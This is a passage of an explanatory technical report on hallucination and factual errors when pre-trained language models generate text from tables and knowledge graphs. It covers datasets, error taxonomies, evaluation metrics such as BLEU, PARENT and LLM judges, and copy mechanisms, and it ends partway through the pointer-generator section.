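# Hallucination and factual errors when pre-trained language models turn structured data into text

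## Turning structured data into text, and the errors that can occur

Data-to-text generation automatically produces natural-language text from structured input, such as a table, a set of database records or a knowledge graph (a network of facts about people, places and things). Its uses include writing weather forecasts, match reports, product descriptions and summaries of patient data. Programs have done this since at least the early 1980s, at first with hand-written rules. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly used pre-trained language models, which are neural networks that first learn from large amounts of general text and are then either trained further or given written instructions for a particular task.

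The text that language models generate from structured data reads well but often contains errors. Kasner and Dusek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, gave new data to three open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and found at least one semantic error in more than 80% of the outputs. Although those models are now old, Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, still describes large language models as fluent but factually unreliable when working with structured data.

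A model that writes a match report from structured data can get the score wrong even though the right score is in the input. Many earlier neural systems had a copy mechanism, a component that assigns probability directly to words in the input. The usual pre-trained models lack this component and produce a player's name by the same process as the word "the". The question is how reliably that process reproduces names, numbers and relations, and what causes its errors.

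### From a table to a sentence

Older systems split the work into a pipeline. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, list the usual stages as content selection (which facts to include), text structuring (their order) and aggregation (which facts share a sentence), followed by several stages of wording and grammar. Each stage needs its own set-up and training data, and each passes its errors on to the next. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, reduce the pipeline to two problems, what to say and how to say it, and note that neural systems make the distinction between them less clear. As a result, when a fact goes missing, a developer has no separate stage to inspect to find out where it was lost.

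A language model reads a string, so the first step is linearisation, which means writing the structured data as one string. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, write the same small graph in three common formats, CSV, JSON and Markdown. One of its triples (facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object) states that Abilene Regional Airport serves the city "Abilene, Texas". In CSV a comma separates columns, so the city becomes "Abilene; Texas", and a model that copied the string perfectly would print a semicolon in the city's name. Mostly, though, the conversion is simple, and van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, calls it almost trivial.

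Next, software splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which Harkous and colleagues built their system, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens that it can combine to spell any name, including names absent from its training data. But a rare surname becomes several tokens, and the model has to produce all of them in the right order.

Text then comes out one token at a time. Write *x* for the linearised input and *y* for an output of *T* tokens. The model gives the whole output the probability

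$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

so each token depends on the input and on everything already written. Suppose a text contains 30 values, and at each of them the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.99, provided that everything before it is right. If the program draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, all 30 values come out right with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If it always takes the most probable token instead (greedy decoding), all 30 come out right. So the error rate belongs partly to the model and partly to the way one reads text out of it.

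Attention connects each new token to the input. An attention layer takes a weighted average over the positions available to it, and the model computes the weights from a learned measure of relevance. Information from a cell containing "24" can therefore reach the point where the next token should be a score, but the architecture does not guarantee that it will.

Pre-training supplies most of the language ability. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, used T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in blanked-out spans of web text and had also been trained on translation, summarisation and question answering. None of those tasks involved writing from structured data. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, took only 5,000 steps for triples and 10,000 for tables. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the human-written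 texts, and the standard objective treats all tokens equally, so "the" counts as much as "24". Prompting skips this stage. The user gives the model an instruction and the data without changing its weights. Researchers call prompting without worked examples zero-shot.

A model can reproduce a fact without copying the input string exactly. One of Kale and Rastogi's inputs listed the birth date of Alvah Sabin, a secretary of state of Vermont, as "1793-10-23", and their model correctly wrote "23 October 1793".

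### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, which differ a good deal in whether the input determines what the text should mention. The last column below follows the classification in *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020), except for the newer QUINTD-1.

| Dataset | Input | Output | Content selection specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 1 to 7 triples from DBpedia, a knowledge graph | Short text covering all the triples | Fully |
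| E2E | 3 to 8 attributes of a restaurant | Short description | Partly |
| WikiBio | Wikipedia infobox about a person | First sentence of the biography | No |
| ToTTo | Wikipedia table with highlighted cells, plus titles | One sentence | Yes, by the highlighting |
| RotoWire | Statistics of a professional basketball game | Summary of several paragraphs | No |
| QUINTD-1 | Weather, phone, ice hockey, health or Wikidata records | Forecast, product description, game report, chart caption or entity description | Only the kind of text, through the prompt |

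What counts as an error depends on how much of the input the text is supposed to cover. In WebNLG, a text that skips a triple is incomplete. In RotoWire, the input averages 628 records and the human summary about 337 words, so every writer leaves out most of the data, and evaluators must decide what a summary needs to include before they can call a missing rebound count an error. ToTTo falls between these cases. Its median table has 87 cells, of which annotators highlighted three. In a table of the sprinter Gabriele Becker's competitions, they highlighted the cells for the 1995 World Championships and her two events there, and the target sentence covers only those cells.

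Five of the six datasets pair each input with a reference text, which is a human-written text used for training or scoring. Some reference texts, mainly in WikiBio and RotoWire, contain facts that are not in the input data. QUINTD-1 has no reference texts. Kasner and Dusek collected new inputs for it from public sources, 200 for each of five domains, because the older benchmarks may be in the models' training data.

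### An invented game and its errors

The table below is invented. Both players are on one team, the Riverton Herons, and the last row gives the team's record for the season.

| Riverton Herons | Points | Rebounds | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Okoro | 24 | 7 | | |
| Mila Brandt | 15 | 11 | | |
| Team record | | | 12 | 8 |

One possible linearisation is:

`Riverton Herons: wins 12, losses 8 | Dana Okoro: points 24, rebounds 7 | Mila Brandt: points 15, rebounds 11`

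Suppose the task is to express everything in the table. Here is a sentence that does so, followed by one example of each main error.

| Type | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Dana Okoro had 24 points and 7 rebounds and Mila Brandt had 15 points and 11 rebounds for the Riverton Herons, who have won 12 games and lost 8. |
| Wrong number | Okoro scored 27 points. |
| Swapped name (entity substitution) | Brandt scored 24 points. |
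| Reversed relation | Brandt outscored Okoro. |
| Unsupported addition | The Herons have won their last three games. |
| Omission | Okoro had 24 points and 7 rebounds and Brandt had 15 points for the Herons, who have won 12 games and lost 8. |

A model can copy every name and number correctly from a table and still get the facts wrong by combining them incorrectly. For example, "Brandt scored 24 points" and "Brandt outscored Okoro" could both be false even though the names and the number appear in the table. *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?* (Yin and Wan, 2022) gives a real example from WebNLG. The input listed Round Rock as the largest city in Williamson County, Texas, and Georgetown as the county seat. The output spelled everything correctly but called Georgetown the largest city.

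The swapped name also shows that the boundaries between error types are not always clear. An annotator can correct "Brandt scored 24 points" by changing either the name or the number, and has to pick one. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, reports that even the number of errors in a text can depend on how one analyses it.

A sentence can be accurate even when no single cell supports it. "Okoro and Brandt combined for 39 points" and "The Herons have won 60% of their games" both follow from the table by arithmetic. The ToTTo annotators used the same rule, counting a phrase as supported if the table states it or if it follows logically. This rule doesn't settle cases with vague words. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C, and there is no good general answer. "The Herons are having a solid season" raises the same difficulty.

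Omissions should be counted separately from hallucinations, because a system can invent nothing and still leave facts out. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts checked outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. BART, a pre-trained model from 2019, had major hallucinations (facts without support in the data) in 40% of its texts and omissions in 25%. The experts found no hallucinations in the texts from a rule-based generator that AI agents had written with GPT-4.1, but 6% of those texts had omissions.

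### When the input itself is false

Faithfulness means that the text agrees with its input, and factuality means that it agrees with the world. The two usually go together, but a text that faithfully reports wrong data is not factual.

Suppose Okoro scored 26 points but somebody typed 24 into the table. The sentence "Okoro scored 24 points" would be faithful to the table, even though it is false. If a system wrote "Okoro scored 26 points" instead, the reader would happen to get the correct score, but the sentence would contradict the input. A developer who wanted a dependable report of the database would be right to count that as an error.

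Input tables do contain errors in practice. In the sample game that Wiseman and colleagues print to introduce RotoWire, the table gives the Miami Heat 103 points and the Atlanta Hawks 95, but the human summary says the Hawks won 103–95. The summary also gives Atlanta the shooting percentage (49) and assists (27) that the table lists for Miami, so the two team names are evidently swapped in the table. A system that followed the table faithfully would report a Miami win. In ToTTo, faulty inputs are common enough that *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) focuses on repairing them.

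*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering might not. Data-to-text researchers normally judge the output against the input. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination across language generation and found that most judged the output against its source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and for eleven it was unclear what the annotators had checked against.

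### What authors mean by "hallucination"

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation, where it covered unsupported content even if true, to today's loose sense of any fluent falsehood. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the now-standard division between intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source can neither support nor contradict. In the survey's basketball example, the table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. Writing "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that Houston has won two straight games is extrinsic, though it may well be true.

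Other authors draw the lines elsewhere, which makes their counts hard to compare:

- For Yin and Wan, an "Inaccuracy Intrinsic" error distorts something in the source and an "Inaccuracy Extrinsic" error introduces something absent from it. Okoro's 27 points contradict the table and are also absent from it, so an annotator could defend either label. Their "Addition" means irrelevant material taken *from* the source, which is no hallucination at all in the sense of Ji and colleagues.
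- Liu and colleagues call a text hallucinated only if it makes a claim that is false in the chosen reference world. With the table as that world, the Herons' three straight wins would come out as "unknown".
- *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* has a class of "minor" hallucinations for slips such as a typo in a name.

Van Deemter tries to classify these errors with logic, where *D* ⊨ *T* means that the text *T* follows from the data *D*. If each follows from the other, the text matches its data. If only *D* ⊨ *T* holds, the text is too weak because it leaves something out. If only *T* ⊨ *D* holds, the text is too strong because it includes everything in the data and adds something. If neither follows from the other, the two may contradict each other or may be independent, and van Deemter separates these cases because they carry different risks. An earlier scheme by Ondřej Dušek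 and Zdeněk Kasner (2020) did not separate them. It recorded a hallucination whenever *T* failed to follow from *D* and an omission whenever *D* failed to follow from *T*, so it counted a single wrong score as both.

Logic of this kind works best on literal content. Reiter discusses a basketball report in which Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count the sentence as a hallucination because most readers will believe that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, and that seems right if what matters is how readers understand the text.

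From here on, hallucination means content that contradicts the input (intrinsic) or that the input does not support (extrinsic), whether or not it is true of the world. Content includes what a sentence plainly implies, as in the Thomas case. A wrong value in place of the right one counts once, as an intrinsic hallucination. Omission means leaving out input content that the task required, and it is not counted as hallucination. Where a study uses different categories, this report gives its definitions with its figures.

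## How factual errors in generated text are measured

The oldest automatic measures of factual errors compare the generated text with a reference text, which is easy because both are prose. Comparing the generated text with the data measures faithfulness more directly, but the program then has to work out what each sentence claims.

### Word overlap with a reference text

BLEU, a 2002 measure from machine translation, counts how many word sequences of the generated text also occur in the reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of its *n*-word sequences that the reference contains, where a repeated sequence counts at most as often as the reference repeats it. If the generated text has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then

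$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference.

In this example, the reference is the faithful sentence about the Riverton Herons: "Dana Okoro had 24 points and 7 rebounds and Mila Brandt had 15 points and 11 rebounds for the Riverton Herons, who have won 12 games and lost 8." Two other sentences are scored against it, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The false one is identical except that Okoro has 27 points. The true one is "Mila Brandt scored 15 points and took 11 rebounds and Dana Okoro scored 24 points and took 7 rebounds for the Riverton Herons, who have 12 wins and 8 losses."

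| Sentence | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (27 points) | 28/29 | 26/28 | 24/27 | 22/26 | 0.91 |
| True, reworded | 24/30 | 15/29 | 7/28 | 4/27 | 0.35 |

The wrong number keeps only 10 of the 110 word sequences from matching. The position of an error affects BLEU more than its size does. If the only error were "lost 9" at the end, BLEU would be 0.96, because fewer sequences include the last word. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of this variation but still gives a game score no more weight than the word "the".

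BLEU also treats the reference as correct. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of the WikiBio references checked contain information that is not in the table. In the paper's example, the reference calls Michael Dahlquist a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table never mentions. A text that puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79, higher than the 0.73 for a text that says he was a drummer from Seattle, which the table supports.

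A more accurate system can score worse on BLEU. Wang (2019), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, trained the same system on the original RotoWire summaries and on versions without the material that the tables didn't support. Training on the trimmed versions raised the share of the system's checkable facts that matched the table from 87.5% to 91.5%, but lowered its BLEU from 16.5 to 10.25 out of 100. BLEU fell mainly because the outputs were much shorter than the untrimmed references.

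### PARENT: overlap with the reference and the table

Dhingra and colleagues proposed the PARENT metric to handle reference texts that contain information missing from their tables. It uses *w(g)*, an estimate of the probability that a word sequence *g* is correct given the table. In the simplest version, *w(g)* is the share of words in *g* that appear anywhere in the table, including its headings.

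Write $G_n$ and $R_n$ for the *n*-word sequences of the generated text and the reference, $\#_G(g)$ and $\#_R(g)$ for the number of times *g* occurs in each, and $\#_{G,R}(g)$ for the smaller of those two counts. PARENT's precision is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_n} \left[\Pr(g \in R_n) + \Pr(g \notin R_n)\, w(g)\right] \#_G(g)}{\sum_{g \in G_n} \#_G(g)}, \qquad \Pr(g \in R_n) = \frac{\#_{G,R}(g)}{\#_G(g)}$$

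So a sequence earns full credit if the reference contains it, and otherwise earns *w(g)*. Recall has one part for the reference and one for the table:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_{G,R}(g)\, w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_R(g)\, w(g)}, \qquad E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{LCS}(\bar r_k, G)}{|\bar r_k|}$$

In the reference recall, the weights *w(g)* reduce the contribution of material missing from the table, so a system loses little by leaving out "Silkworm". For each of the table's *K* values $\bar r_k$, the table recall finds the longest series of the value's words that occurs in the same order in the text (LCS) and divides its length by the value's length. PARENT takes geometric averages of the precision and the reference recall over sequences of one to four words. It then combines the two recalls as $E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}E_r(T)^{\lambda}$, where λ sets the weight of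 the table, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall as the final F-score. The Grateful Dead sentence gets 0.76 and the Seattle sentence 0.84, which ranks them correctly. In a human evaluation of 16 WikiBio models, PARENT also followed people's preferences more closely than BLEU did.

PARENT uses the reference in its precision and in one of its two recall terms, though later papers sometimes wrongly call it reference-free. Parikh and colleagues kept the reference in their version for ToTTo and changed only the table recall, which they limited to the highlighted cells.

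The simplest *w(g)* checks only whether words appear anywhere in the table, so it can miss a number attributed to the wrong player. "Okoro scored 27 points" loses credit because 27 is not in the Herons table. But "Brandt scored 24 points" gets the same credit as "Okoro scored 24 points", because "Brandt" and "24" are both in the table. Only comparison with the reference could distinguish the two sentences.

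Giving full credit for anything in the reference also assumes, as Dhingra and colleagues did, that a system is highly unlikely to write the band name "Silkworm" without finding it in the table. That was reasonable for models trained only on WikiBio, but the band may well appear in a pre-trained model's training data.

### Checking facts one at a time

In a small domain such as E2E's restaurants, developers can write a pattern for every input value, or slot, and search the text for it. The slot error rate is then, in a common form,

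$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{missing} + \text{added} + \text{wrong}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

The Herons table has six numbers. If each counts as a slot, the sentence that leaves out Brandt's rebounds has a slot error rate of 1/6, or 17%. The full sentence that wrongly gives Okoro 27 points has the same rate.

The accuracy of these scripts depends on their patterns, which have to recognise, for example, that "adult-only" means "family-friendly = no". Dušek and Kasner (2020) compared such scripts with expert labels in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. The E2E script correctly classified texts as having an error or not for 99.5% of one neural system's outputs, but for only 88.5% of human-written descriptions, which vary more in wording. It also missed invented details that fit no slot, such as a restaurant "with full service".

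Wiseman and colleagues replaced the patterns with a trained classifier. It takes each pair of a name and a number in a sentence and predicts how they are related, if at all. "Brandt scored 24 points" becomes the record (Brandt, 24, points), and a program can look that up. Let *A* be the records extracted from the generated text, *B* those extracted from the human summary and *S* the records in the table. There are three scores:

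- Relation generation is |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*A*|, the share of extracted records that the table contains.
- Content selection compares *A* with *B*, with precision |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*| and recall |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|.
- Content ordering is a normalised edit distance between the two sequences of records.

Relation generation catches the swapped name that PARENT can miss, because the table has no record (Brandt, 24, points). But its classifier found only about 60% of the relations it should have found in RotoWire texts, and errors in the rest go unchecked. Extraction is even harder in less uniform domains. An extractor that Dhingra and colleagues trained for WikiBio had an F-score of 35%, although the measures based on it correlated with human judgements about as well as PARENT did.

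Wang raises a more basic objection, that the extractor recognizes only the types of record in the table, so a claim of any other type produces no record and doesn't affect the score. "The Herons have won their last three games" would go unchecked. One of Wang's examples is a generated sentence in which the Houston Rockets trail by eight at half-time and then win "on the road", in a game they played at home. If the human summary contains similar phrases, the invented claim can even raise the BLEU score. A text can therefore have a high relation-generation score, because the extracted facts are mostly right, and still contain many invented ones.

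### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner used a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned for this task to check text generated from data, without training it further. Their method first turns each triple in the data into a short sentence with a template. It then checks for omissions by testing whether the generated text entails each fact in turn, and for hallucinations by testing whether all the facts together entail the generated text.

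In one example, the input includes the facts that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." An entailment model first checks whether the output implies each fact. It gives the riverside fact a probability of 0.97 but "Blue Spice is a pub" only 0.04, so the pub fact is counted as omitted. The model then checks whether the input implies the whole output sentence, and gives this a probability of 0.11 because the input doesn't mention children.

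On E2E, the entailment method's verdict (correct, omission, hallucination or both) matched the slot script's 91% of the time. On WebNLG, its accuracy against crowd ratings was lower, though still above 75%. Dušek and Kasner then examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the entailment method right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG ones, so these figures probably understate its accuracy. Its mistakes were often about interpretation. For example, it did not count "cheap" as a correct description of a price below £20.

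The hallucination check gives one result for the whole text and does not locate the error. The omission check works only if it is clear which facts the text should express. This is not clear for a RotoWire summary, so only the hallucination check can be used there.

Entailment scores also depend heavily on the model that produces them. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) collected new Wikipedia tables, had language models write statements about them and paid people to mark the errors. Scores from two entailment models built for tables, TAPAS and TAPEX, had correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 with the human marks. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel highlights written from text descriptions instead of tables. Scores from an older entailment model had a correlation of 0.08 with human judgements, and those from a newer one had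 a correlation of 0.67. Plain word overlap with the description did almost as well as the newer model, at 0.63.

### People who mark every error

These scores need checking against careful human work, which was scarce for a long time. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked people to mark each error in a basketball story rather than rate the whole story. Three workers read every story, and majority vote settled disagreements. To qualify, a worker had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test story, which four of the 18 candidates did.

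The workers sorted errors into six categories: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word (such as "out-scored" for the team that scored less), context error, not checkable and other. A context error is a statement that is literally true but misleading, such as one that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team. When a sentence allowed several corrections, they chose the one with the fewest changes.

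Thomson and Reiter also checked the stories against real-world facts, which they thought was closer to what readers want. If a system had no information about a team's next opponent but guessed correctly, they did not count the guess as an error, although it is an extrinsic hallucination by the definition used here.

The 21 stories came from three neural systems, none of them a pre-trained language model, and averaged 289 words. They contained 418 errors, about 20 each, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. The workers agreed well on the type of error (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect), and most disagreements arose because one worker overlooked an error. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a publishable sports story should have fewer than one error, and a medical report supporting clinical decisions fewer than 0.001.

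When tested against these annotations, the relation-generation metric detected 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It cannot detect other types of error. Earlier papers had reported relation-generation scores above 90%, including for a system whose stories were later found to have 15 errors each.

The protocol costs about $30 per story and takes over an hour of combined reading time, which is too much for routine use. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, therefore invited other teams to find the same errors more cheaply. The organisers gave teams 60 annotated stories for development and tested them on 30 more, which had 622 errors. The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used rules to write true sentences from the game data, picked those most similar to the sentence under test, and then had a language model label the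 errors. It found 69% of the errors, and 76% of those it marked were real. A team from Laval University scored higher, at 84% and 88%, but relied on a human annotator and used software only to highlight suspicious words.

| Error type | Relation generation (2020 stories) | Best automatic entry (2021) | Laval, software plus one person (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 34% | 78% | 86% |
| Name | 39% | 75% | 92% |
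| Word | none | 51% | 68% |
| Context | none | none | 75% |
| Not checkable | none | none | 24% |

The percentages are shares of the human-marked errors that each method found. No automatic entry found any context errors, and every entry missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Only 27 of those 84 were simple errors in a name or value. Another 26 involved comparing two teams, as in "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen were in claims that somebody was the "only other" player to reach double figures, which a checker can verify only by going through the whole team and the preceding text. Thomson and Reiter expected these more complex errors to make up a larger share as systems stopped making the simple ones.

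### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to find or grade errors in another model's output. It needs no reference text or domain-specific training. If it marks the exact words that are wrong, researchers can compare its marks with human annotations.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same guidelines as their crowdworkers for marking errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports written by language models. For each error, the model had to give a reason, quote the words and choose a category. The models' agreement with the crowdworkers, measured by how many characters their marks shared, was low. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.33, or 0.46 ignoring categories (1 would be a perfect match).

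However, the crowdworkers hardly agreed more with each other, and the three strongest models mostly matched or exceeded that level of agreement. The researchers then checked 108 marks from each group by hand and found 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the crowdworkers' fully correct. So a model that performs as well as a crowdworker may still be wrong about half the time. The models differed a lot, though the samples were small. Of the 18 marks checked for each model, ten of GPT-4o's were plainly incorrect, while none of o3-mini's were. The method is appealing partly because o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand texts, compared with about $500 for the crowdworkers.

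Some of the noise comes from how a judge marks errors. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compares inserting tags into the text, quoting the wrong words, and giving their positions. Tagging gave the most consistent results. Giving positions was competitive only when the words in the input were already numbered.

LLM judges are more reliable for ranking systems than for locating errors. In FreshTab, a Llama 3.3 judge had a correlation of 0.53 with the human marks, far higher than the correlations for the two table-entailment models. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with three expert annotators on outputs from four systems, using 12 inputs from each QUINTD-1 domain. The table gives the correlation between the judge's and the experts' average error counts for each system.

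| Domain | All errors | Incorrect fact | Not checkable | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| Health charts | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Weather | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.96 | −0.42 |
| Wikidata | 0.83 | −0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Ice hockey | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Each correlation rests on only four points, so the high values in the first column are weak evidence. With four points, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.9 or more 5% of the time. The −0.18 for Wikidata probably means little either, since incorrect facts were rare there.

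Language-model judges handle the "misleading" category worst, and people do no better. Agreement among the three human experts on this category was close to zero (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.07 at the level of systems, against 0.81 for incorrect facts). On the same 48 weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 7 misleading passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57.

The judges have another, more serious weakness in identifying extrinsic hallucinations, which fall under "not checkable". On the same forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as not checkable and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked one. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 came closest to the human distribution of errors but used this category too rarely. GPT-4o marked far too many errors in this category, and o3-mini marked far too few. Asking the judges to be more lenient made them mark more errors. The human annotations in that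 study were also poor, since only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks.

Kasner and colleagues found that judges flagged harmless rounding as misleading and sometimes misread the data themselves, for example by claiming that a forecast's input had no wind speeds when it did. A judge with a narrower task and more help can do much better. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to decide only whether a model's answer misquoted a table. It was also given the correct answer, which would not be available to someone checking a new match report. Three annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and found about 93% of them right.

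Marking the exact words that contain an error is still difficult, even for newer models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tests models including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges of translations. The overlap between different people's marks had an F1 of at most 0.51, and the models usually agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on minor errors than on major ones, both among people and between people and models. However, Qwen3.5 matched people's decisions about which passages had no errors better than a second person did.

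Omissions need a separate check because a missing fact leaves no words in the text to mark as wrong. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how much of the input each text covered, and the two models ranked the systems almost identically (a correlation above 0.95). This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking depends on which model did the scoring, but both models could still miss the same omissions.

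## Explicit copy mechanisms

Before pre-trained models became common, many neural systems could not write rare names. They had a fixed vocabulary of whole words and, as *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) describes, used a single "unk" symbol for every other word. This is a serious limit for a dataset like WikiBio. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), who introduced it in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, give its vocabulary as about 400,000 words. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) tested a news summariser with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It wrote "UNK UNK" for Muhammadu Buhari, the newly elected president of Nigeria. Tripling the vocabulary did not improve its scores.

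Neural systems also made errors with names that were in their vocabulary. A neural network represents each word as a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. This lets the network apply what it learned about "dog" to "cat", but it also makes rare words easy to confuse. Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016), in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into a Japanese sentence meaning "I'm from Norway".

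The output layer makes this worse. It scores each word *w* by multiplying the word's vector $e_w$ with a vector *h* for the context:

$$e_w \cdot h = |e_w|\,|h|\cos\theta$$

A word with a long vector can therefore score highest even if the vector's direction fits the context less well than another word's. Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that this favours frequent words too much, and they correct it by holding the lengths of both vectors constant.

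One summary from See and colleagues' baseline has several of these faults. Andy Murray had beaten Dominic Thiem 3-6, 6-4, 6-1. In the summary, Murray beat "UNK bedene" 6-3, 6-4, 6-1, so the first set is wrong and the opponent is a different player from the same article.

### Replacing names with placeholders

In delexicalisation, software replaces names and values with placeholders in the input and the training texts. The model learns to write sentences containing placeholders, and the software then puts the real values back. For the Herons table, the model might write "PLAYER_1 scored POINTS_1 points", which becomes "Dana Okoro scored 24 points". The name is spelled correctly however rare it is. Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, counted six neural teams that used this method in the E2E and WebNLG competitions, against three that used a copy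 mechanism.

The model can still choose the wrong placeholder. For example, "PLAYER_2 scored POINTS_1 points" becomes "Mila Brandt scored 24 points", which credits her with the other player's points. Placeholders also hide the values, so a model that receives POINTS_1 and POINTS_2 instead of 24 and 15 cannot determine which player scored more.

Preparing the training data is also difficult, because the software has to find each value in the human-written text. Shimorina and Gardent note that "Barack Obama" in the input may correspond to "the former President of the United States" in the text. They could replace every restaurant name in E2E but not every name in WebNLG. A yes-or-no value, such as whether a restaurant is family-friendly, has no fixed wording to replace, and *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) reports frequent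 errors on such values.

Replacing placeholders with the actual values can also break the grammar. *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples "a Italian restaurant" and "serves fast food food". It used different placeholders for values that start with a vowel and for values that name a cuisine, so that the model could learn where to write "an" and where to leave out "food".

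Czech needs much more than this, because names change their endings. The restaurant Ananta becomes Ananty, Anantě, Anantu or Anantou depending on its role in the sentence, while Café Savoy never changes. Dušek and Jurčíček (2019), in *Neural Generation for Czech*, found an average of 3.84 forms per value in their restaurant dataset. They trained a second network to choose the form from the surrounding words. In 100 sample sentences, always using the most common form produced 57 wrong forms, and the second network reduced this to 25. Giving the generator the real values in the input, while it still wrote placeholders, reduced the number to 10, but errors of meaning rose from 8 to 14.

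Zhou and Lampouras (2021), in *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation*, used a network that takes each value inserted in place of a placeholder and rewrites it letter by letter to fit the sentence. This raised BLEU in Russian from 0.24 to 0.37, but the network also changed "atatürk monument" to "atat erk monument". The method therefore no longer guaranteed correct spelling, which had been the main reason for using placeholders.

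### The pointer-generator

A copy mechanism leaves the names in the input and lets the model copy them into its output. The best-known version is the pointer-generator. See and colleagues built it to summarize news, and other researchers soon applied it to tables.

The model first turns each input word $w_i$ into a vector $h_i$. When it is about to write word number *t*, it has an internal state $s_t$ that depends on the text so far. A small network compares this state with every input position, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

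$$e_i^t = v^{\top}\tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b_{\text{attn}}), \qquad a^t = \text{softmax}(e^t)$$

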